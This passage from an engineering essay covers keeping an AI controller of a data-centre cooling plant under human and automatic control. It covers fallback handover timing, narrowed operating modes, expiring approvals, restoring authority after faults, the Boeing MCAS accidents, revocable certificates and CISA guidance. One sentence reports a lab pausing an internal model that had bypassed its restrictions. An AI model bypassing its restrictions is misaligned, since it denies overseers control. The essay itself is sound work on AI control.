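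When the checker receives a target of 11 °C from the model, handing over to the fallback controller is safer than substituting 10 °C and leaving the model in control. The release's own software already caps the target at 10 °C, so a target of 11 °C means that something inside the release has failed, and substituting 10 °C would correct only one symptom. The fallback controller holds the water at 7 °C by fixed rules, which uses more electricity.

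The hard part is to hand over while the fallback can still rescue the plant. Server rooms overheat when the water reaches 13 °C, and with the storage tank cold, the water warms by 0.5 °C a minute after a chiller trip. If t is the number of minutes from the trip until the standby chiller is cooling, the warmest the water can safely be at the moment of the trip is

T = 13 − 0.5 × t

The checker looks at the plant every 10 seconds, the fallback takes over within another 10, and the standby needs four minutes to start:

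| Situation | Minutes until cooling returns | Warmest safe water at the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Everything as designed | 4.3 | 10.8 °C |
| The checker runs only when the model does, every five minutes | 9.2 | 8.4 °C |
| An operator takes three minutes to understand the alarms and switch | 7 | 9.5 °C |
| The standby is under repair, and the tripped chiller takes ten minutes to restart | 10.3 | 7.8 °C |
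| The storage tank is warm, so the water heats by 1 °C a minute | 4.3 | 8.7 °C |

The water normally stays within 0.5 °C of its target, so a target of 10 °C leaves a margin of about 0.3 °C, and only if everything works as designed. Setting the handover at 12 °C, one degree below the danger point, would leave only two minutes for the rescue, which takes more than four minutes.

The last row shows how a controller can leave its own fallback unable to cope without breaking a limit on the target. Running down the storage tank in the afternoon saves electricity, but if a chiller then trips with the water at 10 °C, the server rooms overheat. The checker therefore has to monitor the tank and the standby as well as the model's commands, and hand over while the fallback can still keep the rooms cool. Engineers should test the fallback from the worst state that the limits allow, which might be water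 at 10.5 °C and every fan at its lowest speed.

Luo and colleagues' controller added its own safety margin. It used several neural networks to predict each reading and rejected an action if the average prediction plus a multiple of the spread of the predictions went over the limit. With a limit of 10.8 °C and a multiple of two, an action with an average prediction of 10.2 °C passes if the spread is 0.2 °C and fails if it is 0.4 °C. This narrows the controller's choices when its predictions are uncertain. But networks trained on the same logs can all make the same mistake, so the plant still needs the separate checker.

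### A policy for the cooling plant

| Mode | Chilled-water target | What starts it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | The model chooses between 6 and 10 °C | A current approval | Either of the other modes |
| Narrowed | The model chooses between 7 and 8 °C | A confirmed drift alarm | A named approver, after a diagnosis |
| Fallback | Fixed rules hold 7 °C | A breach of any limit or condition, an expired approval, or an operator's decision | A named approver, after a diagnosis |

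The narrowed range lowers the upper limit to give the operators more time. After a trip, the water takes ten minutes to warm from 8 °C to 13 °C, compared with six minutes from 10 °C. The narrowed range also raises the lower limit, because a fouled plant may not be able to cool the water to 6 °C and its chillers would run at full capacity trying to reach it.

An alarm counts as confirmed when an engineer looks for a harmless explanation, such as a newly replaced sensor, and finds none. If nobody has reviewed the alarm within 24 hours, the checker treats it as confirmed, so that an unanswered alarm cannot leave the model with its full range.

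False alarms will sometimes narrow the range unnecessarily. With the CUSUM settings in the sample manifest and six independent daily signals, a false alarm comes about every 173 days, or 42 times in 20 years. If each one keeps the plant in the narrowed range for a week, and the plant uses 4% more electricity in that range, false alarms add less than 0.2% to the electricity bill over the 20 years.

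The rules can still conflict, as they did for Luo and colleagues. Suppose the target is 9.5 °C when the checker narrows the range to 8 °C or less. The rate limit lets the target fall only to 9 °C in the next cycle, so every possible command breaks a rule and the plant goes into fallback unnecessarily. The policy has to allow three cycles, or 15 minutes, for the target to come down.

### MCAS and authority that grew

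Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional software, not AI, but it is the best-documented case of a controller that gained authority without an adequate reassessment. The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a steep angle to the airflow. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to bring the nose down.

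*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how Boeing designed the function for medium speeds and later extended it to low ones. After a revision in March 2016, pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a motion simulator, and Boeing kept their classification at "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

The reassessment's tests moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and recorded how pilots reacted, but they did not simulate the faults that might make MCAS act wrongly, such as a false reading from an angle sensor. In the two accidents, a false reading also set off a stall warning and made the airspeed and altitude displays disagree. Boeing had assumed, in line with official guidance, that pilots would recognise the stabiliser's movement and counter it immediately. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Robert Sumwalt,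 the board's chairman, said that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the regulator expected.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2022) lists several safety issues in its review, including MCAS's use of a single angle sensor, its repeated commands, and how far it could move the stabiliser. In the table at the start of this section, the repeated commands fall under rate and the distance falls under range. MCAS could move the stabiliser again five seconds after pilots corrected it. Lion Air flight 610 recorded more than 20 automatic nose-down movements in six minutes before it crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people.

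The crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 157 people, shows why a stop switch is not always enough. The flight data suggest the crew cut power to the stabiliser's motor. But the stabiliser stayed where the automatic commands had left it, and the pilots had to keep pulling back on the control column to hold the aircraft level. Shortly before impact the power was apparently back on, and another automatic command followed.

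The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports and was examining Boeing's assumptions, so its report is not a full account of either crash. Applied to the cooling plant, the report suggests that engineers should test the wider range by simulating the broken sensor that would cause a wrong target, with every alarm that would sound at the same time, and measuring how long operators take to respond. This would be a better test than commanding 10 °C and seeing whether an operator notices.

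### Restoring authority

On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same sensor fault, with a different crew. The captain cut the power to the stabiliser motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and cut it again for the rest of the flight. After landing, he reported to an engineer that the displays disagreed. On the next flight the two sensors still differed by about 20 degrees, and MCAS was active again.

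A program can narrow a controller's authority by itself because a mistake wastes only a little electricity. Restoring authority by mistake could destroy a room full of servers, so restoration needs a diagnosis and a named person who accepts it. An alarm that has stopped is weak evidence that the fault is gone, because narrowing changes the conditions that triggered it. If a worn pump causes trouble only when the target is above 9 °C, a plant restricted to targets between 7 and 8 °C will run normally however long it is observed.

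The engineer should state the cause, show that the repair removed it, and test the plant in the range the model will regain. At the cooling plant, this might mean running for a week between 6.5 and 9 °C before returning to the full range. If nobody finds a cause, the model stays in the narrowed range until it passes revalidation. The operations manager, who did not make the diagnosis, then signs a short record with the cause, the tests, the release hash, the restored limits and a new expiry date. An operator who wants to clear an alarm should not be able to restore the limits alone.

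Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing had to satisfy a board of advisers on the changes to MCAS. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that the board accepted the final version of an integrated safety assessment dated 25 August 2020. The board had also asked Boeing to explain how its analysis of whole functions related to its analysis of individual failures, a connection the original MCAS tests had left out.

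AI laboratories have begun to restore authority in a similar order. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused an internal model that had bypassed its restrictions, built tests from the failures, replayed some of them under new monitoring, and then restored limited access.

### Approvals that expire

An expiry date forces somebody to review an approval that everyone has forgotten. Suppose each year there is a 10% chance of an unreported change that invalidates the approval. After ten years without a review, the chance that at least one such change has happened is 65%.

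Expiry can also stop a healthy controller at a dangerous moment. The sample revalidation record for release 7 expires on 31 July, which is a poor choice of date. Suppose the fallback, which runs the chillers less efficiently, can deliver 8 MW of cooling, and a hot afternoon needs 8.5 MW. If losing a 3 MW chiller warms the water by 0.5 °C a minute, a shortfall of 0.5 MW warms it by 5 °C an hour. If the fallback took over at two o'clock with the water at 7 °C, the server rooms would overheat by about quarter past three.

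The simplest remedy is to choose a date in the cool season, such as 31 March, when the fallback can easily carry the load and the owner has weeks to finish a late review. The checker should warn the owner early enough for a full revalidation and hand over at night with the standby chiller ready. It should never stop sending commands. A supplier with 40 plants also needs to spread the dates, or its engineers will face 40 reviews in the same month.

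Even with well-chosen expiry dates, a clock that jumps forward by a year will make every approval appear expired, whatever the season. The checker should therefore compare two clocks and report a jump as a fault. Limit breaches can also happen on the hottest afternoon, so the operators need a list of offices whose cooling they can cut to save half a megawatt.

Letting authority expire carries the least risk when the controller returns to a narrower range that engineers have already tested. If an engineer widens the range for a four-hour trial, the extra authority should expire automatically, because the engineer may forget to withdraw it.

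### Revocable certificates and automatic replacement

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes that regulators and insurers treat a signed certificate as an AI system's licence to operate. The certificate would state the system's permitted scope, any conditions, the hash of the evidence, an expiry date and whether it has been revoked. The issuer could revoke the certificate after an incident, a change beyond the approved scope or the discovery of false evidence, and would automatically suspend or revoke it if drift pushed the system's scores below their thresholds.

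The proposal ties permission to a particular use of a model in a particular place, which suits a controller. A system passes if its scores for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability all reach a threshold. But Saparning defines the risk score by the probability and severity of harm, so a high score would indicate a dangerous system unless the scale is reversed. The paper also gives no procedure for handing a running plant to another controller when the certificate lapses. Saparning presents a specification and an argument, and reports no implementation or experiment.

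*Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G* (Ghassemi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for mobile networks in which a large language model supervises small learned controllers. When a controller drifts, the system first recalibrates its inputs, then retrains it on recent data. If a fixed number of attempts fail, the system switches to the best alternative from a register, or to fixed rules if there is none. A person makes the final decision on high-impact actions such as replacing a controller.

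The researchers tested part of this on one workstation, with an imitation register and imitation controllers. They injected drift, and the system went from recalibration to a swap, logging each step. The run did not reach the fixed rules or use a real network. For the detector, they recorded only that it detected the injected drift, and they left the choice of test, threshold and time window to a later study.

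The order of the steps would be wrong for the cooling plant, because a drifting controller stays in charge while the system tries to repair it, and the fixed rules come last. That may be acceptable when a mistake means slower downloads. At the plant, the checker should first narrow the controller's range or hand over control, and the engineers can then repair the model without rushing. A recalibrated or retrained model is also a new, untested release, so automatic swaps should be limited to releases the owner has already validated and signed.

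### Human approval and manual skill

The most direct official advice on these questions is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published this voluntary guidance in December 2025. "Operational technology" means the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and to make sure that every process with AI in it can revert to conventional automation or manual control. It also advises them to include procedures for bypassing or replacing the AI in the plant's existing safety and incident plans. It warns that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

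CISA leaves each owner to set the thresholds, and its worked example of monitoring is a predictive maintenance system that can only read plant data. Its guidance is therefore little help in deciding when to hand over control. CISA does recommend buying equipment whose AI features the operator can switch off, and an owner should write that requirement into the contract.

Having a person approve each decision can be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. If the controller at the cooling plant makes one decision every five minutes, an operator would have to approve 96 in an eight-hour shift. Two minutes of thought on each would take more than three hours. If one decision in 10,000 is badly wrong, the operator would see one about every 104 shifts, or roughly five months of work, and few people would still be reading carefully by then. A person approving decisions for 40 such plants would get a decision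 every 7.5 seconds.

CISA warns that AI in direct control can cause trouble that escalates before operators notice. Where AI changes the control logic, CISA suggests adding points for human intervention at safety thresholds or changes of state. At the cooling plant, people could set the range and decide when to start an extra chiller and when to restore the controller's authority. They might make a few such decisions a day. The checker would handle anything that has to happen within two minutes.

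Operators also lose the skill to run equipment they no longer run. CISA lists this as a risk of relying on AI, along with missing a danger because the AI missed it. Someone who joined the Yokkaichi plant after 2022 may never have adjusted the column's valves by hand. CISA recommends training staff to check the AI's output by other means, such as a separate sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

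Practice on the real plant is affordable. If the fallback uses 10% more electricity than the model, running the plant on it one day a month adds about a third of 1% to the bill. Over 20 years, this tests the handover 240 times. For part of that day, an operator can run the plant by hand, with a colleague standing by and the fallback ready to take over.

The authority policy also uses the operпators' response times from these drills. When the limit checker is out of service, an operator has to notice a chiller trip and start the standby. If that takes three minutes, the water must be no warmer than 9.5 °C when the chiller trips. If the drills show that operators now take six minutes, that maximum drops to 8 °C, and the model's highest target on such days has to be lowered to 7.5 °C until practice makes them faster.
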